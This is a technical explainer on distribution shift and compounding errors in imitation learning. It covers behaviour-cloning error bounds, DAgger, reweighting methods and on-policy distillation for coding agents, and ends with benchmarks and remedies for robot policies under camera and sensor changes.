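A learner's actions affect what it sees next, so it can meet inputs that are missing from its training data even if it has the expert's sensor, drives on the same roads and copies a rule that never changes. Suppose a car learns to keep its lane from drivers who stay within 20 centimetres of the centre. A small steering error takes it 40 centimetres left of the centre. The car has no training examples from that position, so it is more likely to make a second error, which takes it further out.

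Let pₜ(x) be the frequency of each state x at step t when the expert acts, and qₜ(x) the frequency when the learner acts. The expert's rule is the same in both cases, so the change from pₜ to qₜ is covariate shift for a learner that observes the state. But the target distribution qₜ depends on the learner's policy and changes with every round of training.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at yellow lights and receives its own previous action as an input. Like the dashboard light in the earlier example, that input predicts the driver's next action very well. If the car brakes by mistake, that braking becomes an input that leads it to brake more.

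### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the expert's states, averaged over the steps. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake, the training data put no limit on the cost, which can be 1 at every remaining step, so the expected extra cost is at most

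Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell note that some tasks reach it.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10, a tenth of the maximum cost. A learner reaches this bound if it gets the first step wrong in 10% of runs, never recovers, and makes no other mistakes on the expert's states. If the chance of a mistake is 0.001 at every step and every mistake is permanent, the expected cost is 4.9. If the learner always recovers immediately, the expected cost is 0.1. Doubling the number of steps doubles the expected cost for the learner that recovers immediately, but quadruples the bound.

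### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for each step, using the states that the earlier policies lead to. This is impractical for long tasks. Ross and colleagues replaced it with *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), which trains a single policy:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
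3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data and retrain on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, when the policy is still poor, as long as the expert's average share of control falls towards zero over the rounds.

To see why this helps, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Letting the learner act for one more step matters only if it disagrees with the expert there. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert acts from then on. If ε is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, each extra step adds at most uε on average. Going from no learner steps to T of them therefore adds at most

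uTε

The *recoverability* condition is that u stays small as T grows. An expert can steer a car back to the centre of its lane within a few steps, so u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't help, and u can be as large as T. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.1 for u = 1, 0.5 for u = 5, and 10 for u = 100, which is no better than the earlier bound.

The quadratic bound uses the error on the expert's states, while the linear bound uses the error on the learner's own states, where a low error may be harder to achieve. Ross and colleagues proved that, for suitable loss functions, at least one of DAgger's policies has an error on its own states close to ε_N after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and it will be high if the model can't represent the right corrections.

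DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Its main drawback is the amount of expert time it requires. A human has to say how far to turn the wheel at each moment without feeling the car respond, which is hard to do accurately.

### When demonstrations are enough

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, including an easy one and a hard one. In the easy regime, the learner's model can represent the expert's rule exactly, so more data can drive the error to zero, leaving none to compound. In the hard regime, the model can't represent the rule and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Without further help from the expert, error growth with T² is then unavoidable.

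In the regime in between, which they call "Goldilocks", the model is still imperfect, but no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. With C = 5, u = 1 and the error rate and horizon used above, the bound is 0.5 instead of 10.

Spencer and colleagues also dispute de Haan and colleagues' claim that policies that receive past actions failed because of causal confusion. The learner in those experiments observed every relevant variable, so cloning should recover the expert's rule, given enough varied data and a flexible enough model. In the dashboard example, a learner that watches the road could match the driver on every image. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, using better optimisation and different models, and found that it performed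 reasonably well.

On seven standard control tasks, cloning from 25 demonstrations mostly came close to the expert's performance. It scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated walking robot, but 3,353 against 4,186 on a four-legged one. Spencer and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and provide little evidence about compounding errors on real robots.

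Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave the easy regime a precise theory. They study cloning with the *log loss*, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Let R be the largest possible total reward, n the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the expert is deterministic and is one of those policies, the learner's reward falls short of the expert's by at most

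8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the maximum reward, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof uses the probability ρ that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a task. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The learner loses at most R if they disagree, so its expected loss is at most Rρ. The older argument is a special case with R = T and ρ at most Tε, which again gives T²ε. That argument then assumes that with n demonstrations, ε falls only in proportion to 1/n, however long each demonstration is. Foster and colleagues proved that with the log loss, ρ itself falls in proportion to 1/n.

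This requires a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and in tasks with a reward at every step, the loss from cloning can again grow with T². DAgger can reduce this to uT. With shared parameters, DAgger has no such general advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which no method, even one that queries the expert, can reduce the loss below the order of T/n.

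An expert that acts partly at random is harder to copy. The worst-case loss then shrinks only as 1/√n, and when every step has a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

In experiments on the walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the normalised loss stayed the same or fell slightly as the tasks got longer.

### Experts that the model can't represent

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the learner can't represent the expert's policy. This can happen when the learner sees less than the expert, or when a small language model is trained to imitate a larger one. Next-token prediction is a form of behaviour cloning in which the state is the text so far.

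Error here is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, which Foster and colleagues also use in their proof. Even if the best available model has an error of ε², training with the log loss can select one with an error on the order of Tε², where T is the number of steps. If ε² is 0.001 and T is 100, the error could be 0.1 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. This can happen because the log loss adds up errors step by step on the expert's states, and a model with a low sum can still produce worse complete trajectories.

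The data contain enough information to avoid this growth. The ρ-estimator, which compares whole distributions, comes within a constant factor of the best model, but it requires too much computation to use in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no loss that adds up separate penalties for each step can avoid a factor of order T in the worst case. For a simple class of language models, efficient algorithms can't improve on this factor by much under a standard cryptographic assumption.

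### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces, a learner can get very close to the expert's action but almost never matches it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that fits a smooth function from n noise-free examples. Its average error can be as small as about 1/n, yet its predictions still differ from the true values with probability one. The learner therefore disagrees with the expert somewhere in every task, so ρ is 1 and the bound of Foster and colleagues gives no useful guarantee.

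Small errors can grow even in a system that is stable on its own. Suppose a deviation halves at each step if the learner does nothing, and the expert applies a correction of −0.8 times the deviation. If the correction is added to the halved deviation, the next deviation is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 times the last one, so it shrinks. If the controls work in reverse, the same correction makes the next deviation 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 times the last one, so it grows.

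The main proof of Simchowitz and colleagues uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show the learner which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. Any learner limited to smooth policies that are deterministic, or whose noise is the same in every state, has an error when run for T steps of at least the order of 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

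The result applies however the learner uses the demonstrations, but it has exceptions. Learners that know how the system responds can restrict themselves to stabilising policies. Plain cloning also succeeds if the demonstrations cover the area around the expert's path densely enough, and more complex policies can succeed too. In a simulation of the difficult system, ordinary cloning drifted badly. A *diffusion policy*, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better. It improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time, probably because deviations then had time to shrink before the policy reacted to them. Sending no commands at all caused larger errors at first, but they didn't build up, and this approach eventually did better than every learned policy.

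If the system is unstable on its own, no method that relies only on demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

The results above are compatible because they make different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Growth with the number of steps T |
|---|---|
| Fixed error rate on the expert's states, no recovery | T² |
| Fixed error rate on the learner's own states, cheap recovery | T |
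| Fixed error rate on the expert's states, no state more than C times as common for the learner, cheap recovery | T, multiplied by C |
| Deterministic expert among the learner's policies, shared parameters, log loss | None, as a share of the total reward |
| Expert not among the learner's policies, log loss | Squared distance from the expert up to order T times the best possible |
| Continuous actions, smooth policy, unknown system | Exponential, up to a cap |

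The walking robot also has continuous actions, yet longer tasks did not increase its losses. The exponential result describes the worst case among stable systems, and many robots tolerate errors better than that.

### Weighting whole trajectories

If the learner can't question the expert, it could try to correct the shift by reweighting the demonstrations. The direct approach is to give each recorded trajectory the ratio of its probability under the learner's policy π to its probability under the expert's rule:

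w = Πₜ π(aₜ|xₜ) / p(aₜ|xₜ)

The probabilities of the world's responses cancel because they are the same for the expert and the learner. But the ratios of action probabilities multiply across steps, so their spread grows with each step. Suppose the expert turns left or right with equal probability at each junction, and the learner turns left 66% of the time. The average squared ratio for one step is then 0.66²/0.5 + 0.34²/0.5, or about 1.1, which is a mild shift. After 100 independent steps it is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The effective sample size is the number of demonstrations divided by this figure, so 10,000 demonstrations give an effective sample size of less than one.

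The problem is even worse with deterministic policies, because if the learner and the expert disagree at one step, the recorded trajectory gets a weight of zero and the data doesn't contain the trajectory the learner would have followed.

### Weighting states

Many trajectories can lead to the same state, so weighting each state by qₜ(x)/pₜ(x) is often better. If the state in the junction example records only the last turn, the average squared weight stays at about 1.1 however long the task is. But if the state includes the full history, as it does for a language model, each state's weight is again the product of ratios.

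Estimating these weights requires knowing where the learner will go, which depends on the policy that the weights are supposed to improve. Spencer and colleagues break the circle with a simulator, in a family of methods called ALICE. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates how common each state is compared with the demonstrations, reweights the demonstrations and trains again. The expert doesn't have to answer any new questions. If the average error of the weights is at most γ, the extra cost is at most

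Tu(ε + γ)

Here ε is the weighted error rate. The bound is linear in T, but it requires the expert to have visited every state the learner reaches. Since estimated weights can be extreme, Spencer and colleagues often flatten them by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, as in ordinary reweighting.

Another version of ALICE compares the states that follow the learner's actions with those that follow the expert's. This version can work without a limit on the weights, but the learner must be able to return close to the expert's distribution in a single step. Cloning already did so well on the standard benchmarks that ALICE could show little improvement.

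Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, use no simulator. Their method, DrilDICE, mainly addresses demonstrations that record some states too often, for example because a camera in one room takes more pictures than the others. The learner doesn't know the right frequencies, so it prepares for the worst plausible ones:

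1. Find the state frequencies that would make the current policy's average error as large as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from the recorded frequencies.
2. Consider only frequencies that some policy could produce, so that visits to each state match the rate at which the task starts there or other states lead there.
3. Retrain the policy with the resulting weights.

Without the second condition, the worst case could put all the weight on a single state, even one that no policy would visit often. The weights can also protect against the learner's own drift, but only if the learner's state frequencies are among those considered.

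In a test with four connected rooms, the researchers raised one room's share of the data from 9% to 40%. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert 100, cloning scored 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. In the worst quarter of runs, the scores were 55 and 80. On three simulated robots with unbalanced data, DrilDICE had the best average in 17 of 18 settings. For a walking robot with half of the data from typical states, DrilDICE scored 74 and cloning 23.

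However, weighting the data can't make up for data that is missing. When the recordings for one robot came mostly from late in each run, DrilDICE scored only 5.7 and cloning 2.4.

### Truncated ratios in language-model training

Reinforcement learning of language models often uses answers from a slightly older version of the model to update the current one. If the current version gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a 1% higher probability than the older version did, the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely under the current version.

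*Proximal policy optimisation*, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this product by using a separate ratio for each token. It also clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. With that range, if a token contributed to a good answer, raising its probability more than 20% above its old value does not improve the training objective any further. Other methods truncate the ratio at a fixed limit, like the capped weights described earlier.

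Both approaches reduce variance but introduce bias. Even without clipping, a ratio for the next token corrects only for how likely each version of the model is to choose that token, not for how likely each is to produce the text before it. The approximation is good while the two versions are similar, so developers regularly generate new answers with the latest version.

### Students and teachers taking turns

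Language-model agents that write software can take dozens of turns to search files, edit code and run tests. Each turn becomes part of the input to the next, so an early mistake can put the agent in a situation that its training examples don't cover. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by letting a small student model act alone while a larger teacher evaluates each token the student writes. The student learns to bring its token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

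Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, point out two drawbacks of the method. A weak student gets stuck early, so the teacher's feedback is wasted on hopeless situations. It also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

In their alternative, published in May 2026, a random draw decides at every turn of a task whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher's chance of acting falls as training proceeds. The teacher also records what it would do at every turn, and the student learns to reproduce those actions. In a second version, the student acts alone up to a random point, and then the teacher finishes the task.

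The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The students trained on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of problems from GitHub.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
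|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Mixed turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Mixed turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. The results cover 466 of the benchmark's 500 problems, because the other 34 didn't run in the test environment. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither gap is conclusive by itself, although both favor mixed turns. On 100 held-out SWE-Gym problems, mixed turns led by one problem with the smaller student and three with the larger. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative, because that method trained on only 293 problems, compared with 2,338 available to the others.

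Other measurements support the idea that the gain comes from training on situations the student itself reaches. Li and colleagues let the 4-billion-parameter students act alone and measured how far their token probabilities diverged from the teacher's. The cloned student's divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126, while that of the student trained with mixed turns stayed near 0.10. The teacher's help mattered most at the start. After about 3,000 training samples, the student trained with mixed turns solved 20% of a 100-problem subset, and the one trained with on-policy distillation solved 13%.

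### Learning when to stop

None of these methods makes a policy safe in an environment that responds differently to its actions. A driver who has learned only on dry roads might approach a bend on ice at the usual speed. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the learner stop when its training no longer determines the right action. The learner has an expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the same expert's states from the new one, as in dashcam footage.

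The SeqRejectron method starts with every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. It picks one to act and a small group of others as *validators*. At each step, the validators also choose an action for the current state, and the learner stops as soon as one of them disagrees with the acting policy.

The expert is one of the policies that fit the demonstrations, but the learner doesn't know which one. The learner therefore needs a set of validators in which at least one disagrees with the acting policy no later than the expert would. Suppose we draw K validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the further policy disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% for 19 validators. A result from game theory then gives a way to choose validators that works on average against every policy that fits the demonstrations,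 including the expert. The number of validators needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the task.

For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and its cost before stopping in the new environment is close to the expert's over the same steps. With n trajectories from each environment, the stopping rate and the extra cost, measured as a share of the maximum cost, both shrink in proportion to √(log|Π|/n), ignoring smaller factors. The number of steps has no separate effect on either.

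The constants in the theorem are large. With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and 10,000 trajectories from each environment, the theorem guarantees only that the learner stops in at most 18% of training runs and that its extra cost is at most 71% of the maximum. With a million trajectories from each environment, these bounds fall to about 2% and 7%. The guarantees improve more slowly with data when the expert acts partly at random.

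The theorem doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the new environment. If conditions there are very different, the learner may stop immediately every time, which satisfies the guarantee but isn't much use. The basic guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after stopping, and a car that stops steering halfway round an icy bend is still in danger. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and performance is measured over the whole journey. The learner then has to hand over control while the expert can still recover.

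## Robot policies tested under camera and sensor changes

If someone knocks a robot's camera, the robot misjudges where objects are, and its mistakes can then compound as described in the previous section.

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. *World-action models* also learn to predict how the scene will change. Both learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations.

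### Pairs of runs that differ in one event

Two runs of the same policy can differ long before a camera moves, which makes it hard to tell what the camera change did. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, a benchmark from September 2026, avoid this by running each simulated task twice:

1. Run the policy without any added change and record its actions.
2. Restore the same starting state and replay those actions until the gripper first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object.
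3. Make one change, such as moving the camera, and leave it in place.
4. Let the policy try to finish the task.

The two runs in each pair have the same state and history up to the change, so any difference in outcome must come from the change. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight changes.

Moving the camera or adding noise to its images changes the sensor model but not the state, while moving the object that the robot is reaching for changes the state. Moving either the camera or the object can make the object appear in a new part of the image, but the arm should change course only if the object itself has moved.

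### Losses by type of change

Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen policies as their developers had released them. All did worse when the camera or sensor changed, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points on average. The table shows the success rates of eight policies in per cent, followed by the difference in percentage points for four of the events.

| Policy | No change | With a change | Camera shift | Sensor noise | Lighting | Object moved |
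|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3 | 66.9 | −17.9 | −20.6 | +0.6 | −32.0 |
| π0.5 | 79.7 | 65.7 | −23.9 | −22.3 | +0.2 | −34.6 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | +0.9 | −27.5 | +0.1 | −43.7 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1 | 39.4 | −31.5 | −67.9 | −7.6 | −34.7 |
| X-VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | −55.9 | −30.0 | +0.7 | −52.3 |
| Light-WAM | 54.8 | 37.3 | −3.0 | −40.4 | −0.9 | −40.7 |
| Fast-WAM | 42.0 | 24.0 | −28.1 | −43.1 | −3.6 | −30.4 |
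| SmolVLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | −14.7 | −18.5 | −2.3 | −23.9 |

Camera shifts and sensor noise, which the benchmark groups as observation changes, together lowered success rates by 13.3 to 49.7 points. Sensor noise, which also blacks out part of the image, reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. A policy that is robust to one sensor change may not be robust to another. HiMem-WAM and Light-WAM lost almost nothing when the camera moved, but lost 27.5 and 40.4 points under noise. Lighting changes, which also affect how the camera renders a given state, lowered no policy's success rate by more than 7.6 points.

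SmolVLA has the smallest average loss only because it rarely succeeded even without the changes. The changes made it fail 56.1% of the tasks it could otherwise do, whereas they made MolmoAct2 fail 20.8% (1,336 of 6,427). MolmoAct2 also succeeded at 264 tasks that it would otherwise have failed. The averages slightly understate the effect of a change that does occur, because they include runs, up to about 12% of the total, in which the gripper never got close enough to trigger the change.

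The simulator checks that a moved object is visible, supported and within reach, but some tasks may still be impossible for the robot to complete. This uncertainty matters less for camera shifts and noise, which don't change the physical task.

Delay is another possible cause of the losses. The policies plan several actions at a time and finish them before taking a new observation. Six policies carried out an average of 2.0 to 7.5 previously planned actions after the change. Zhang and colleagues varied the interval between observations for four policies on 800 pairs, and the change still caused losses of 11.1 to 23.0 points at every setting.

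X-VLA performed worse when it received new observations more often. With a change midway through the run, it succeeded in 39.2% of runs when it received a new observation every 16 actions and 10.8% when it received one every two. Executing several actions between observations also helped the diffusion policies in the previous section, although X-VLA's plans also became shorter in this test.

### A camera that moves at the start or midway

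After a camera shift, a policy may fail because it can't work from the new view or because the switch interrupts what it was doing. Zhang and colleagues compared these explanations by adding a third run in which the camera is in its new position from the first image. They did this for three policies on all 1,000 camera cases and repeated it for X-VLA with smaller shifts. The table shows success rates in per cent.

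| Policy and size of shift | No shift | Shift from the start | Shift midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, quarter | 68.2 | 36.0 | 51.7 |
| X-VLA, half | 68.2 | 7.0 | 29.1 |
| X-VLA, full | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5, full | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM, full | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

With a quarter of the usual camera shift, X-VLA loses 32.2 points if it has the new view from the start and 16.5 points if the camera moves midway through the task. Doing the first part with the old view therefore avoids about half of the loss. The 32.2-point loss reflects how well X-VLA performs under the new view throughout, including any errors that follow from earlier ones.

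The comparison doesn't show exactly how that earlier progress helps, because runs with a midway shift also spend less time in the new view, pass through different states and have a different number of steps left when they first see it. Getting close to the object could account for part of the benefit, but the published counts suggest it doesn't account for all of it. At a quarter shift, 881 of the 1,000 runs with the new view from the start came within 18 cm of the object, and 360 succeeded. With the old view, 916 runs got that close before the camera moved, and 517 succeeded.

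If nearly all successes came from runs that got close, the success rates after getting close were 41% and 56%. The rates may differ because a path chosen with the old view leaves the gripper better placed, as the theory of compounding errors would predict. But the two groups don't contain exactly the same cases, so the difference could also reflect which tasks are in each.

At full shift, X-VLA had more trouble getting close to the object. It failed 106 cases when it had the new view from the start but completed the same cases in both other conditions. In 74 of these, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object, compared with 18 of 189 such cases at a quarter shift.

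Switching views during a task can also cause failures. In 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded with either view throughout but failed when the view changed partway. In 13 of these, no actions chosen before the change were left to carry out, so delay can't explain all the failures. HiMem-WAM's average stayed stable because it lost 66 tasks and gained 67.

### Cleaning the image

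For sensor noise, Zhang and colleagues tried a repair that requires no retraining. Before each decision by X-VLA, a program checks the images for noise and black patches. If it finds either, it fills in the patches and smooths the image.

On 300 cases, the method raised success after the onset of noise from 40.7% to 47.7%, and success without noise hardly changed. It rescued 33 runs but caused 12 to fail that would have succeeded. The gap between success with and without noise narrowed from 26.0 to 19.3 points. The method needs no target data, but its designers have to anticipate the kind of damage. It also can't recover details that the noise destroyed.

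### Two views of one state

The remedies for camera shifts rely on the fact that the right arm movement in a given state doesn't depend on where the camera stands. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use this directly by training on pairs of images that show the same state from different cameras. They label both images with the demonstrator's action and penalise the policy for responding differently to them.

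Like the diffusion policies in the previous section, the policy turns random numbers into an action step by step. At each step, a network predicts the direction in which to move them. Let u be the correct direction, m the average of the predictions from the two images, and δ half the difference between them. With the penalty, the training loss is approximately

‖m − u‖² + 2.8‖δ‖²

Without the penalty, the factor of 2.8 would be 1. The penalty therefore adds no information about the right action, but makes disagreement between the views count more heavily.

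In simulation, Huang and colleagues made 338,575 image pairs by restoring recorded states and rendering each from two camera positions. On tasks with moved cameras, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded 87.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% for a policy trained on the same images without the penalty and 16.8% for one trained with a single camera. When they applied the penalty to images of different states, success fell to 25.8%, because this pushes the policy towards the same action in every state.

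Those test cameras came from the same range of positions as the training cameras. When the training range was narrower, the penalty still helped if the test camera was further round the table, at a new distance or turned to a new angle. But it made results worse at a new height and slightly lowered success from the original position.

The real-robot test used three synchronised cameras for training and three new camera positions for testing. The table shows successes out of 30 for each task.

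| Task from new camera positions | Same data, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Put a battery in a box | 17 | 23 |
| Close a laptop | 26 | 30 |
| Take headphones off a stand | 5 | 14 |
| Total out of 90 | 48 | 67 |

From the training positions, the totals were 80 without the penalty and 79 with it, so the benefit was specific to new views.

### Estimating where the camera is

A robot arm's commands are normally relative to its base, while its images are relative to the camera. If the camera turns, the same movement in the image requires a different command. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, train a policy to predict the movement as seen from the camera and, separately, the camera's position and orientation relative to the base. A fixed formula then converts the movement into a command.

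If R is the camera's rotation and τ its position, a point c in the camera's coordinates is at Rc + τ in the base's coordinates. For a movement from c₀ to c₁, the position cancels:

(Rc₁ + τ) − (Rc₀ + τ) = R(c₁ − c₀)

The command is therefore affected by errors in the estimated rotation but not in the estimated position. In the real-robot tests with the camera turned by 15°, the estimated position was off by 27 cm and the rotation by 9.4°. That rotation error can put a 10 cm movement about 1.6 cm off target, which the policy may be able to correct at its next observation.

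Li and colleagues added this method, CamVLA, to two existing policies. In simulation, with training views every 15° and test views in between, it raised success from 33.2% to 51.4% for π0 and from 28.4% to 38.4% for GR00T N1.7. Giving the π0 version the true camera pose instead of an estimate raised success only to 52.3%, so pose errors did little harm. With training views 45° apart, success was 21.2% with the estimated pose and 26.3% with the true one. Most of the loss from sparser views must therefore have another cause, probably that the images look unfamiliar.

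The real-robot tests covered five tasks. The table gives successes out of 300 for each angle by which the experimenters turned the camera.

| Policy | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 190 | 160 | 118 | 48 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 237 | 204 | 166 | 88 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 194 | 156 | 107 | 44 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 242 | 217 | 159 | 99 |

In these tests, CamVLA mostly made the policies better overall, with gains at every angle including 0°, and did little to reduce the number of successes lost when the camera was turned by 15°. π0 lost 149 successes with CamVLA and 142 without it, while GR00T N1.7 lost 143 with it and 150 without it. CamVLA also didn't help with every task. At 15°, π0 succeeded at wiping a table 14 times out of 60 without CamVLA and 11 times with it.

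### Images without actions

Demonstrations from many cameras are expensive, but photographs of a scene in which nothing moves are cheap. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, use such photographs to train the part of the policy that processes images, alongside ordinary behaviour cloning on demonstrations. They add three objectives:

- Give images of the same state similar features, and images of different states different features.
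- Predict how the camera's pose differs between two images.
- Predict where the important objects are in an image.

The images vary in viewpoint, lighting and clutter, and many are synthetic. Averaged over these three kinds of change, the method's success rate was about 40 percentage points higher than behaviour cloning's and 18 points higher than that of a variant that used images from generative models. The generative models could produce views turned by about 30° but failed at larger angles.

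Yang and colleagues also trained on DROID, an existing collection of robot recordings that shows each state from only two cameras. From new viewpoints, the robot put a pen in a cup in 60% of trials and a book in a container in 70%. With 20 trials per method, these rates have standard errors of about 11 percentage points, so modest differences between methods are uncertain.

More varied images helped too. With ten versions of each state, success from new viewpoints rose from 27% with 100 simulated environments to 43% with 10,000.

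Huang and colleagues had less success when they gave a policy an extra set of features designed to stay the same across views. The policy succeeded in only 15.3% of the tasks with moved cameras, no better than with single-camera training. It could still rely on the original image rather than the extra features. Yang and colleagues train the image features that the policy has to use, which may explain the different result.

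### States without actions

*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (Liu and Cao, 2025) uses data from the target domain. The source and target are simulated racetracks that have the same shape but look very different. In the source, an expert can label any state with an action. In the target, the learner has only a small set of images and the car's state in each, with no expert actions.

The method trains the image features so that, for each state, they have the same distribution in both domains. Matching only the overall distributions could fail if the target images show some parts of the track more often than the source images do, just as matching histograms failed when a disease became more common.

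As in importance weighting, a classifier's odds give a ratio, here p(l, x)/q(l, x) for the features l and the state x. Multiplying it by a separate estimate of q(x)/p(x) gives p(l|x)/q(l|x). The average logarithm of this ratio over source examples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two feature distributions given the state, and the policy learns to reduce it while imitating the expert in the source.

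If the match is perfect, Liu and Cao prove, the policy's average imitation error is the same in both domains. For an imperfect match, they prove that the target error is at most

J_p + α√(2γ(L + σ)/(1 − γ))

Here J_p is the source error, α is the largest possible error, L is the remaining divergence between the features, and σ is the divergence between the images. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later steps. The bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee here. With γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible error once L + σ is above about 0.005, and σ will be far larger for tracks that look so different. It also stays above the source error when the features match perfectly, even though the two errors are then equal by the first result.

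The experiments are better evidence. Across 20 policies trained on different-looking tracks, those with a smaller estimated divergence generally drove better in the target. Liu and Cao then trained with 128 to 2,048 target images. They found that policies trained with their method drove at least as far as those trained using DAgger with expert labels in the target, and still did well with 256 images. However, they report each policy's longest distance, not how often it completed the track. Choosing the best result also requires test drives in the target, which the method is meant to avoid.

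### Data that each remedy needs

| Remedy | Extra data or help in training | Data from the new sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Image cleaning | None | None, but the designers must anticipate the damage |
| Consistent actions | Images of the same state from several cameras, with actions | None if the training views are similar enough |
| Camera-pose estimation | Demonstrations from several cameras with known poses | None |
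| Invariance co-training | Varied images of static scenes, some with known camera poses | None |
| State-conditional alignment | An expert who can label source states | A few hundred images with known states |

The success rates can't be used to rank these methods, because the tasks and camera changes differ. Huang et al. and Li et al. also switched off the robot's wrist camera, which doesn't move when someone knocks the main camera. A robot that keeps its wrist camera on may have a smaller drop in success rate. The main tests also used the new view from the start, the condition in which X-VLA did worst.

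Of these methods, only state-conditional alignment learns from the new sensor before deployment. It uses pairs of images and states sampled from the target's sensor model. If the learner knew that model exactly, it could correct for the new sensor as in the icy-road example.

### Views that hide the object

Even with the consistency penalty, the robot failed to take the headphones off the stand in 16 of 30 attempts from new camera positions, compared with 6 of 30 from the training positions. It did worst with the highest camera, succeeding in four of ten attempts with the penalty and none without it. Huang and colleagues found that most failures happened just before contact, when the new views hid the thin headband and a small error in the gripper's angle made it miss. Li and colleagues also reported failures when the arm blocked the camera's view or the object was at the edge of the image.

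When the headband isn't visible in an image, the best prediction is again an average over the movements that might be right, and the consistency penalty can't make it more precise. The penalty could even worsen predictions from clear views by pulling them towards that average, but it probably did little harm here, since the totals from the training positions were similar.

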